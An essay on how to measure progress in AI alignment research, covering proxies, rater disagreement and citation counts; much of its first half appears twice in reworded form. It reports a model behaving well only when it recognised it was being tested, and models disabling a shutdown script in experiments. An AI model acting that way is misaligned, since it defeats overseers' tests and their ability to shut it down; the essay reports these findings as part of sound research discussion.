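# Measuring progress in alignment research when researchers disagree about which results matter

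## What alignment research produces and why its value is disputed

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. A modern language model learns its behaviour through a training process that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its answers score well, but it can score well for reasons nobody wanted. Alignment researchers look for training methods that avoid this, ways to detect it, and evidence or arguments that both will still work once AI systems are more capable than the people who check them.

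Alignment researchers have no agreed way to measure progress in their field. Candidate measures include citation counts, the number of problems solved from published lists, benchmark scores, contests in which investigators look for a behaviour that someone has planted in a model, and expert judgement. All of them depend on someone's view of which results matter, and researchers hold very different views on that.

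### What the field puts out

Researchers group alignment work into agendas, each with a shared problem and shared methods. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, begins with value learning, which means teaching a model objectives that match what people want, for instance by training it on human ratings of its answers. It then lists scalable oversight, which means supervising a model whose work people cannot easily check, perhaps by having AI systems debate each other in front of a judge. The third agenda is the study of what goes wrong when training pushes hard on an imperfect objective. The author warns that the list probably leans towards the areas they know best. Another large agenda is interpretability, which means trying to work out what a model is computing by looking inside it.

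*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is a yearly catalogue of the field's output. Its compilers went through every alignment paper on the preprint server arXiv and every post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, and spent about two hours on each entry. Its website, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, gives about 800 links for 2025, against about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. These counts are only a rough measure of what the field produces. The compilers explain the rise by saying "We looked harder and the field has grown", and nobody can say how much each factor contributed. They also had to exclude papers that use the word "alignment" in another sense, and they list organisations that were active but published nothing. They filtered the links partly with a language model, and a commenter on the review found that three outputs listed for the commenter's own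 group had correct links but invented titles.

Alignment researchers publish much of their work as papers, but a good deal of the argument happens in forum posts. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which had set out to reverse-engineer neural networks, changed direction in late 2025. It explained the change in a long post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and some of the sharpest objections are in the comments. The post also describes other things the field produces, including tools, test models and negative results. One tool is the steering vector, a direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) that researchers add or subtract to push its behaviour one way. To make a test model, one group of researchers trains a hidden goal into it so that a second group, which isn't told the goal, can practise extracting it. One negative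 result concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which the team had worked on. These networks rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features, which people then try to interpret. The team predicted that classifiers built on those features would hold up better than others on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

Alignment research also produces theorems. Proofs are among the easiest results to check, but Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on whether AI systems could take over alignment research, points out that the contribution of formal alignment work usually lies in expressing an intuitive notion, such as agency, in mathematics. A proof can't show whether the mathematics captures that notion, so two readers can agree that a theorem is correct and still disagree about whether it applies to AI systems at all.

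Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. Some work can be measured with a number, such as how often a model flatters its users. Some resembles ordinary experimental science, where results inform predictions and further experiments. People can't check what he calls conceptual research with experiments or proofs, so they evaluate it by thinking and arguing. He thinks humans have a weak record at this kind of evaluation, and cites philosophy and political debate as evidence. He also reports that some people in the field consider conceptual work basically the only kind that matters, while others consider it basically irrelevant. If that is right, researchers disagree about the value of whole categories of work as well as individual papers.

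### Proxies, reliability and validity

Nobody can observe progress in alignment directly, so anyone who wants to measure it has to choose a proxy, a measurable stand-in. Social scientists have long dealt with this problem, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought their vocabulary to computer science. One of its simplest examples is socioeconomic status, for which income is a common proxy. Measuring by income understates the status of an artist who has a fortune but earns little.

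Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Jacobs and Wallach cite the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years of experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems in which people and AI work together, distinguishes stability over time, agreement between different versions of a test, and consistency among a test's parts. When people do the scoring, reliability also depends on whether different raters agree, which can be measured statistically.

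Validity is the degree to which a measure tracks what its users want it to track. A measure can be reliable, giving consistent answers, and still have very little validity. For example, some American health systems pick patients for extra care with models that predict each patient's future costs, assuming that costs reflect needs. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with the same needs because they had less access to care, and only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black.

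The DeepMind team gives a secondhand example from alignment research. Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, and measured a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour. Repeating the tests would presumably have given the same result. But the zero reflected the model's ability to spot tests. The model had become much better at recognising them, and it behaved well when it did. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations and reran the tests, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The correction was only partial, so the true rate may not be 8% either.

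*Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on the evaluation of AI agents, lists the standard checks for whether a measure is valid. The measure should cover the whole of the thing, not only the part that is easy to measure. It should correlate with some outside criterion, agree with measures of related things, and stay independent of measures of unrelated ones. The outside criterion is the difficult one for alignment research. A school can compare its entrance exam scores with students' later grades, but nobody can yet compare this year's research scores with how the next decade's AI systems turn out.

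People may also disagree about how to define what is being measured. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, and the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Bean and colleagues single out alignment benchmarks as a category that often has this problem and give "harmlessness" as an example. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish disagreements about measurement from disagreements about values. People who share an understanding of fairness may still disagree about which formula captures it, which is a disagreement about measurement. If they understand fairness differently, they disagree about values, and arguing over formulas won't resolve that.

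### Four disputes

Two alignment researchers may disagree about the value of a result for any of several reasons, and it helps to know which.

Researchers may disagree about whether a result is true. Some experiments appeared to show language models resisting shutdown. In these experiments, a model solves maths problems one at a time at a command line. It learns that asking for another problem will trigger a shutdown, and it has access to the shutdown script. Sometimes it disables the script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. One can read this as a first sign of self-preservation. A DeepMind team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in this setting and found that the model was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the maths and to allow the shutdown. When the team added a line to the prompt giving shutdown absolute precedence, the model complied every time.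 The team works for the company that makes Gemini and tested only one model in one set-up, so a sceptic may want more evidence. Because the dispute is about what is true, a sceptic can gather that evidence by running the same experiment on another model.

Researchers can agree that a result is true but disagree about how useful it is, because they disagree about whether it will carry over to more capable systems. Work on very small models is one example. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, describes training small models from scratch so that few of their internal connections have any effect. In 2022 researchers had explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. In the new models, half a dozen channels and neurons explain a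 behaviour of roughly similar complexity. The author concedes that the method cannot scale to the largest models, but thinks it is valuable because we would learn from a fully understood small model how to understand a bigger one. The DeepMind team leaves toy models and tiny language models off its list of settings that are useful from several points of view, because it thinks they are so far from frontier models that researchers too easily end up studying quirks that will not generalise.

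This dispute stems from a disagreement about what future AI will look like. The OpenAI author expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, to look very different from current models. The author therefore wants knowledge that will remain useful after those models are replaced, and argues that many practical fixes will certainly break at some point. The DeepMind team expects that if AGI comes soon, the first dangerous systems will look fairly similar to today's. This factual question will eventually be answered, but nobody can test it yet, and funders and researchers have to make decisions without the answer.

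Researchers also disagree about which danger to worry about. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed people who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Asked for the one thing that worried them most, 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs. I would not rely on the exact figures, because fewer than one in twelve of the people invited replied and the answers are more than two years old.

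## What alignment research produces and why its value is disputed

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers train a modern language model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its answers score well, but a model can score well for reasons nobody wanted. Alignment researchers look for training methods that avoid this, ways to detect it, and grounds to think that both will still work once AI systems are more capable than the people who check them.

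Alignment researchers have no agreed way to measure progress in their field. Candidate measures include citation counts, the number of problems solved from published lists of open problems, benchmark scores, contests in which investigators look for a behaviour that someone has planted in a model, and expert judgement. All of these depend on someone's view of which results matter, and researchers' views on that differ widely.

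### What the field puts out

Researchers sort the work into research agendas, each with a shared problem and shared methods. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, begins with value learning, or teaching a model objectives that match what people want, for instance by training it on human ratings of its answers. The second agenda is scalable oversight, or supervising a model whose work people cannot easily check, for instance by having AI systems debate each other in front of a judge. The third is the study of what goes wrong when training optimizes strongly for an objective. The author warns that the list probably leans towards the areas they know best. Another large agenda is interpretability, which tries to work out what a model is computing by looking inside it.

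*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a yearly catalogue, gives a rough count of what the field produces. Its compilers went through every alignment paper on the preprint server arXiv and every post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, and spent about two hours on each entry. The catalogue's website, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, gives about 800 links for 2025, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The compilers explain the rise by saying "We looked harder and the field has grown", but they do not say how much each factor contributed. They also excluded papers that use the word "alignment" in another sense, and they list organisations that were active but published nothing. They filtered the links partly with a language model, and a commenter on the review found that three outputs listed for the commenter's own group had correct links but apparently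 invented titles.

Much of the field's output consists of papers, but a good deal of the argument happens in forum posts. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which had set out to reverse-engineer neural networks, changed direction in late 2025 and explained why in a long post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Some of the sharpest objections are in the comments. The post also covers a fair range of the field's other output, including tools, test models and negative results. One tool is the steering vector, a direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) that researchers add or subtract to push its behaviour one way. To make a test model, one group of researchers trains a hidden goal into it so that a second group, who do not know the goal, can practise extracting it. One negative result concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which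 the team had worked on. These networks rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features, which people then try to interpret. The team predicted that classifiers built on those features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but by and large they did not.

Alignment research also produces theorems, whose proofs are relatively easy to check. But Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on whether AI systems could take over alignment research, points out that much of the contribution of formal alignment work lies in expressing an intuitive notion in mathematics. A proof can't show whether the mathematics captures that notion, so readers who agree that a theorem is correct can still disagree about whether they can learn anything from it about AI systems.

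Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. Some work can be measured with a metric, such as how often a model flatters its users. Some resembles ordinary experimental science, where results inform predictions and further experiments. People evaluate what he calls conceptual research by thinking and arguing, without experiments or proofs to rely on. He thinks humans have a fairly weak record at this kind of evaluation, and cites philosophy and political debate as evidence. He also reports that some people think conceptual alignment work is basically the only kind that matters, while others think it is basically irrelevant. If he is right, people disagree about the value of whole categories of research as well as individual papers.

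### Proxies, reliability and validity

Nobody can observe progress in alignment directly, so anyone measuring it has to pick a proxy, something measurable that stands in for that progress. Social scientists have long faced this problem, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought their vocabulary for it to computer science. One of the paper's simplest examples is income as a proxy for socioeconomic status. Income understates the status of an artist who has a fortune but earns little.

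Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Jacobs and Wallach cite the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years of experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems in which people and AI work together, distinguishes stability over time, agreement between different versions of a test, and consistency among a test's parts. When people do the scoring, reliability also depends on whether different raters agree, which can be measured statistically.

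Validity is the degree to which a measure tracks what its users want it to track. A measure can be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, and still have very little validity. For example, some American health systems choose patients for extra care using models that predict each patient's future costs, on the assumption that costs reflect needs. But Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different costs because their access to care differed, and only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black.

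The DeepMind team recounts an example from alignment research. Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, and found a misaligned behaviour rate of 0%. Repeating the tests would presumably have given the same result, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The original result had therefore tracked the model's ability to recognise tests. The 8% figure may not be the true rate either, because the correction was only partial.

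*Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on the evaluation of AI agents, lists the standard checks for whether a measure is valid. The measure should cover the whole of the thing, not only the part that is easy to measure. It should correlate with some outside criterion. It should also agree with measures of related things and not with measures of unrelated ones. The second check is hard to apply to alignment research. A school can compare its entrance exam scores with students' later grades, but nobody can yet compare this year's research scores with how the next decade's AI systems turn out.

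Researchers may also disagree about how to define the property being measured. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, and the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested. The paper singles out alignment benchmarks as a category that often has this problem and gives "harmlessness" as an example. Jacobs and Wallach usefully distinguish disputes about measurement, in which people share an understanding of fairness but disagree about which formula captures it, from disputes about values, in which they understand fairness differently. People whose dispute is about values would do better to say so than to argue about formulas.

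### Four disputes

Alignment researchers who disagree about a result's value may be disagreeing about any of several things, and it helps to know which.

Researchers may disagree about whether a result is true, and further evidence can help settle such disputes. In some experiments, language models appeared to resist shutdown. The model solves maths problems one at a time at a command line. It learns that asking for the next problem will lead to its shutdown before it has finished them all, and it has access to the shutdown script. Sometimes it disables the script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. One can read this as a sign of self-preservation. A DeepMind team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in this setting and found that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the team made clear in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the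 model complied every time. DeepMind makes Gemini, and the finding covers one model in one set-up, so a sceptic could reasonably ask for more evidence, which running the same experiment on another model would provide.

A true result can still be of doubtful use, because researchers disagree about whether it will carry over to more capable systems. Work on very small models is one example. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, written in a personal capacity by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, describes training new models from scratch so that their inner workings are sparse enough to follow. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model using a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. In the new models, half a dozen channels and neurons explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity. The author concedes that the method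 cannot itself scale to frontier models but thinks it is valuable because researchers would learn a lot from one fully understood small model about how to build the next. The DeepMind team leaves toy models and tiny language models off its list of robustly useful settings and holds projects that use them to a higher standard. It thinks such models are so far from frontier models that researchers too easily end up studying quirks that will not generalise.

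This dispute reflects different expectations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The OpenAI author expects AGI to look very different from current models, and so wants findings that will still be useful after those models are obsolete. The DeepMind team expects that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will look fairly similar to today's. This is a factual question that will eventually have an answer, but nobody can test it now, and researchers have to choose what to work on in the meantime.

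Researchers also disagree about which dangers to worry about. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed people who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). When respondents were asked for their single biggest worry, existential risk made up 3% of answers and alignment and control 4%, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs. The respondents were AI researchers in general, fewer than one in twelve of those invited replied, and the answers are more than two years old. Because the question allowed only one worry, the results also don't show how many people would have put extinction second. O'Donovan and colleagues take a side in this dispute. They object to an earlier survey of 2,778 researchers that asked for the probability of human extinction,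 because they think that framing shuts out other concerns.

Still, no single danger came close to a majority, and the value of a result depends on which danger someone fears. A tool that reliably uncovers hidden goals in a model addresses something close to the main problem for someone who fears models with goals of their own, but it is almost irrelevant to someone who fears criminals, since a criminal could make good use of a perfectly obedient model.

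Researchers also disagree about whether the goal is to understand a model or to get some task done. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged new designs largely by how closely they reproduced a model's activations for a given number of active features. In retrospect, the team could not tell what a lower but non-zero error meant, and it concluded that it had learned far more from proxy tasks, which are concrete tasks with a clear measure of success. One such task was suppressing a model's awareness of tests, where SAEs did not beat simple steering. SAEs did help researchers discover unexpected things inside a model, but the team concluded that they were not useful enough to justify the field's investment and moved its effort elsewhere. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) presented the change as a shift in priority from complete understanding to work that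 researchers can validate on today's models.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* does not contest those SAE results, but it argues for a different goal, which is to understand the model. It compares this understanding to using a proper debugger, which suddenly reveals all of one's wrong assumptions, and compares the alternative to changing settings until broken software works again. The essay offers its own measures, such as whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and admits that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest of them. A reply to the essay argues that full human understanding is out of reach anyway, because AI systems absorb much of the detail of the world and no person can hold all of it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* instead criticises the pragmatic approach, arguing that once researchers compare interpretability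 on set tasks with methods that need fewer resources, they keep whichever method wins, whether or not anyone understood anything.

The DeepMind team has a good test for a proxy task, which is whether succeeding at it would really make you believe you were closer to your final goal. The answer depends on the final goal, which the two camps disagree about. The disputes also affect each other. The OpenAI author wants understanding partly because it should carry over to future systems, so evidence that AGI will resemble current models would weaken but not eliminate the case for seeking it.

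### Two groups, four results

In an example with invented numbers, two groups of researchers use the same form to rate four results out of 10. Group one wants tools that work on today's models, while group two wants general knowledge that would still apply if people built AI differently.

| Result | Group one | Group two | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: new SAE design | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |
| B: auditing tool | 9 | 5 | 7 |
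| C: theorem | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| D: negative result | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Group one ranks the results B, A, D, C, and group two ranks them C, D, B, A. The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.8, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means exactly opposite ones. Yet three results tie at 5.5 in the last column, which shows the averages. That average summarizes D reasonably well, since both groups think it middling. It doesn't reflect either group's view of C, a theorem that one group considers nearly worthless and the other considers the best result on the list. A reader who sees only the averages cannot tell these cases apart.

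Suppose C and D appear in year one and A and B in year two, and each year's total rating measures that year's progress. The total rises from 7 to 17 by group one's ratings and falls from 15 to 8 by group two's. Combining these into a single trend requires giving group one's ratings a weight w and group two's a weight 1 − w. The combined change is then 10w − 7(1 − w), or 17w − 7, which is zero when w is 7/17, about 0.41. Above that weight the field is speeding up, and below it the field is slowing down. Equal weighting is also a choice, and it gives a modest rise from 11 to 12.5.

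A bigger panel would reduce random variation in the ratings, but it would not resolve the disagreement between the groups. Jacobs and Wallach write a measurement of a person's height as the true height plus an error. If the ruler is not biased, the errors cancel and the average of many measurements approaches the true height. Ratings contain errors of this kind too, because a rater may be tired, skim the paper, or give a 7 where she would have given a 6 the day before. If these errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of n independent ratings from one group has a standard error of 2 divided by the square root of n, which is 1 point with 4 raters and 0.2 with 100. With 100 raters from each group, one could be confident that group one's view of the SAE design is very near 8 and group two's very near 3.

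The result would be a very precise picture of the disagreement. Value disagreement, meaning a lasting difference between groups over which results matter, does not average out, because it is not error around a shared true value. If all the ratings of A are pooled, the average approaches 3 + 5w, where w is now the share of the panel that comes from group one. With 30 raters from group one and 10 from group two, w is 0.75, A averages 6.75, and the yearly total rises by 5.75. With 10 from group one and 30 from group two, A averages 4.25 and the total falls by 2.75. Making either panel a hundred times larger in the same proportions would hardly change its result. Both measurements are highly reliable, but whoever chose the raters determined whether the total rose or fell, perhaps without noticing.

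Jacobs and Wallach mention a case where averaging fails for height. Men on dating websites overstate their height more often than women do, and by more, so collecting more profiles does not remove the error. A tape measure would remove it, but no comparable tool exists for measuring the worth of a theorem. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, complaining that effective altruists had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, without working out who was right. A disagreement that lasts ten years is unlikely to be just noise in people's ratings.

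Evidence can still change the ratings. If tools that worked on small models kept working on much larger ones, some of group two might raise their 3 for the SAE design, which would narrow the gap between the groups. Someone would still have to choose the weight by deciding whose aims the measure should serve.

A few conclusions hold whatever weight is chosen. Both groups rank the auditing tool (B) above the SAE design (A), so B beats A. They agree on none of the other five pairs.

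## Citation counts

Citation counts don't require a panel of raters, because researchers already record the earlier work they drew on in their reference lists, and a database can add up those citations across thousands of papers. But to turn these counts into a score for alignment research, someone has to choose a database, decide which papers count as alignment, set a time period, and choose which other papers to compare with. All of these choices affect the result, some of them greatly.

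### From reference lists to a score

The free research database OpenAlex takes each paper's reference list from publishers' records or from an open-access PDF. According to OpenAlex's help page *Citations*, it matches each reference to a work in the database, using a permanent identifier if there is one and less reliable details otherwise. It drops references to works it does not hold. A blog post missing from OpenAlex could therefore appear in a hundred reference lists without any of those citations being counted.

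Gaps like this affect some of the field's best-known work. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities. They found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex and had to collect them from the company's website. Their data also seem to lack a 2022 OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. The data include only an earlier version, with no citation count.

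Deciding which papers count as alignment research is harder still. Most available data cover "AI safety", which usually includes alignment and neighbouring topics such as robustness to attack. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which publishes data on research, lists 11,829 AI safety articles with an American author for 2019–2024 and puts the American share at 21%, which implies a world total of roughly 56,000. Over the same years, three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted only 585 AI safety papers, according to a language model's classification of every accepted paper by title and abstract. Much of the gap must come from counting three conferences instead of a whole literature, but the two counts presumably also use different definitions of AI safety.

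Searching by keyword misses papers too. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) found 128 papers through a search and another 44 in their bibliographies, so the search had missed about a quarter of its collection. A list compiled by hand contains what its compilers already thought important. *What holds AI safety together?* used 200 papers chosen to represent what practitioners regard as the canon. A commenter estimated that adding everything on a few organisations' own publication lists would bring the total to 400 or 500.

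OpenAlex counts citations from the year of publication and the three years after it. It then divides by the average for comparable works:

score = c / e

c is the number of citations a paper received in those four calendar years, and e is the average of c over all works of the same type, year and subfield. A score of 2 means the paper received twice the average number of citations. Dividing c by e is called field normalisation, and it is meant to avoid penalising a philosopher for working in a field where people cite less.

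The score depends heavily on the choice of subfield. In an example with invented numbers, a database files an alignment paper with 12 citations under machine learning, alongside three papers with 18, 20 and 30. The average is 20, so the alignment paper scores 0.6. If the database instead files it under philosophy, alongside papers with 2, 3 and 7 citations, the average is 6 and the same 12 citations score 2.0. The move also lowers every other paper's score, because it raises the average in both subfields. The machine learning paper with 30 citations drops from 1.5 to about 1.3, and the philosophy paper with 7 drops from 1.75 to about 1.2. In a real subfield with thousands of papers, the effect on the others would be tiny, but the effect on the paper that moved would be just as large.

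Differences of this size occur in practice. The publisher Elsevier's *Field Weighted Citation Impact Calculation example* includes a publication with 108 citations in two journal categories, which average 26.50 and 13.35 citations. It would score 4.1 in the first category and 8.1 in the second. Elsevier combines the two averages, which gives a score of 6.08. OpenAlex puts each work in a single subfield, so it would have to pick one. In *Adoption of OpenAlex FwCI*, a discussion among users of the database, one user found that OpenAlex's scores were on average about 1.5 to 1.7 times those of Elsevier's tool SciVal, and suspected that the two define fields differently. OpenAlex says its many uncited works may also raise its scores, because they lower the average that each work's citations are divided by.

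Normalised scores have a more basic problem as a measure of a field's progress. If alignment has a subfield to itself, the average score in that subfield is 1 every year by construction, regardless of the quality of the research. If alignment belongs to a larger subfield, its average can rise, but only relative to the rest of that subfield. Normalised scores can help compare papers of the same age, but measuring change across a whole field requires raw counts, which rise when the field grows.

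### Growth without better results

The Emerging Technology Observatory's country figures for 2019–2024 are raw averages.

| Country | AI safety articles | Growth in articles | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 48.1 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 35.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 32.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 37.8 |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 13.0 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 39.8 |
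| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 50.9 |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | 32.0 |
| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 25.5 |
| Japan | 931 | 130% | 26.9 |

Raw citation averages partly reflect the age of the articles, so an American average almost four times India's doesn't mean that American articles are almost four times as good. India's output grew almost sixteenfold over the period, so much of it is recent and has had little time to attract citations. Age can't explain every difference, since Australia's output grew faster than America's and its average is slightly higher.

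Growth in the number of safety papers also increases the supply of citations, because each new paper cites earlier work. Safety papers made up 9 of the 2,701 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2019, 101 of 6,619 in 2023, 370 of 8,905 in 2024 and 744 of 12,249 in 2025. In 2026, they made up 999 of the 11,979 accepted at ICLR and ICML alone.

Suppose that each safety paper cites ten safety papers from the year before. If the field publishes the same number of papers every year, the average paper receives ten citations the following year. With the real conference numbers, the 370 papers from 2024 make 3,700 citations to the 101 papers from 2023, or about 37 each. The 744 papers from 2025 make 7,440 citations to the 370 papers from 2024, or about 20 each. The total doubles because the field grew, while the average almost halves because that growth slowed. Neither change depends on the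 quality of the research. Real papers also cite older work and work from other fields, which reduces these swings but does not eliminate them.

From 2019 to 2025, the number of accepted papers at the three conferences grew about 4.5 times, while the number of safety papers grew about 83 times. The pool of papers likely to cite a safety paper therefore grew much faster than the pool for a typical AI paper of the same age. Comparing safety papers only with other safety papers from the same year, rather than with all of AI, would cancel this effect.

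The sources of citations have also changed. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with retrievable text did. This may mean that alignment ideas have spread beyond the people paid to promote them or, less encouragingly, that more ordinary work on chatbots now counts as safety research.

### Do citations reflect the size of a group?

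If researchers mostly cite their own group, a large group's work will get more citations than a small group's, regardless of merit. The best-documented split is between AI safety researchers, who focus on risks such as deception and loss of control, and AI ethics researchers, who focus on bias, accountability and current harms.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labelled a paper pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched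 both. They labelled authors similarly, based on their papers, and dropped those with a single paper, leaving 4,564.

By Roytburg and Miller's measure, 83.1% of collaborations joined authors from the same category. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both, so it isn't an average of them, and since 51% of the remaining authors were mixed, it depends heavily on how one treats mixed authors. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two communities, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the connection depends on a few people. However, the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so a few people connect most of this network regardless of the labels. The separation between the communities did survive the same check, as only 16.9% of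 safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, against 21.5% with shuffled labels.

Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship instead of citations because they consider citations a noisy signal of influence. People can read and cite work by authors with whom they would never write a paper. Roytburg and Miller say that their findings show social and institutional separation, not necessarily a lack of intellectual exchange.

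Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, come closer to measuring citations. They assembled 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers. They added preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers because safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted entirely to it and much of its newest work appears as preprints. They had a language model record whether each paper made any reference to the other field. About 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers did not.

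This supports the idea that papers mostly cite work in their own field, and the true separation may be greater than these figures suggest. A safety paper with sixty references counts among the 40% that cite the other field even if only one of them is to a paper on fairness. Most of the papers in that 40% mentioned the other field only superficially. Still, 40% is a lot for two communities that supposedly ignore each other, and more than one would expect from the co-authorship figures alone.

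A bigger group does not necessarily have more citations per paper, even if researchers cite only their own group. Suppose one group publishes 1,000 papers a year and another publishes 100, and each paper cites ten of its own group's papers from the year before. The large group collects ten times as many citations in total, but the average is ten in both. Size does help the most famous papers. If 30% of each group's papers cite the group's founding paper, that paper gains 300 citations a year in the large group and 30 in the small one. A ranking of the most-cited alignment papers will therefore favour the largest agenda, while a ranking of agendas by average citations will favour the fastest-growing one.

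The data on averages fit this reasonably well. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of 692 papers on AI bias, found a rank correlation of 0.073, close to zero, between the number of papers from each of 11 countries and their median citations. For the ten countries in the table above, the rank correlation between articles and citations per article is 0.43, which could easily be chance with so few countries. Neither test could detect a modest effect, and countries are only a rough stand-in for schools of thought, since a German researcher may belong to any school.

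How often a paper is cited seems to depend more on which institution published it than on how many papers that institution publishes. Strauss and colleagues counted generative AI papers of every kind and credited each institution according to its share of a paper's authors. OpenAI had 64 papers with an average of 278 citations, while Carnegie Mellon had 878 with an average of 19. After adjusting for topic, they found that a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being in the most-cited 1%. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports a similar advantage for AI research more broadly. The companies may do better research, have access to better models, or simply be famous, and citation counts don't distinguish between these explanations.

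### What a count misses or misreads

The history of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) shows how badly citation databases fit the way alignment researchers publish. A forum index, *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, lists an interim report on the method from December 2022, nine months before the best-known paper on it. That paper exists as a preprint, Cunningham (2023), *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*; as a conference paper with a different author order, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024); and as a forum version with "Directions" instead of "Features" in the title. A database that doesn't link these versions will split the paper's citations. Anthropic's rival paper of October 2023 came out on a website for its interpretability research, a kind of site that OpenAlex tends to miss.

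The gap varies by agenda. Of the 2,328 safety papers that the three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, 657 were on interpretability, but only 27 were on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what an agent is, and 9 on control, which tries to keep AI systems safe even if they are misaligned. Most work on agent foundations and control appears elsewhere. In the earlier example of two groups rating four results, a citation count limited to conferences could easily have left out the second group's favourite, which was a theorem.

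Forum readers vote on posts, and the 2022 interim report has 155 points. LessWrong, which hosts much of this discussion, also runs a yearly review to select the older posts that have "most stood the test of time". In a notice on *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, the forum version of the SAE paper, LessWrong says it hopes the review is better than votes at judging lasting value. Votes and reviews fill part of the gap left by citation counts, but forum readers do the judging, so an agenda whose supporters publish elsewhere is at a disadvantage there too.

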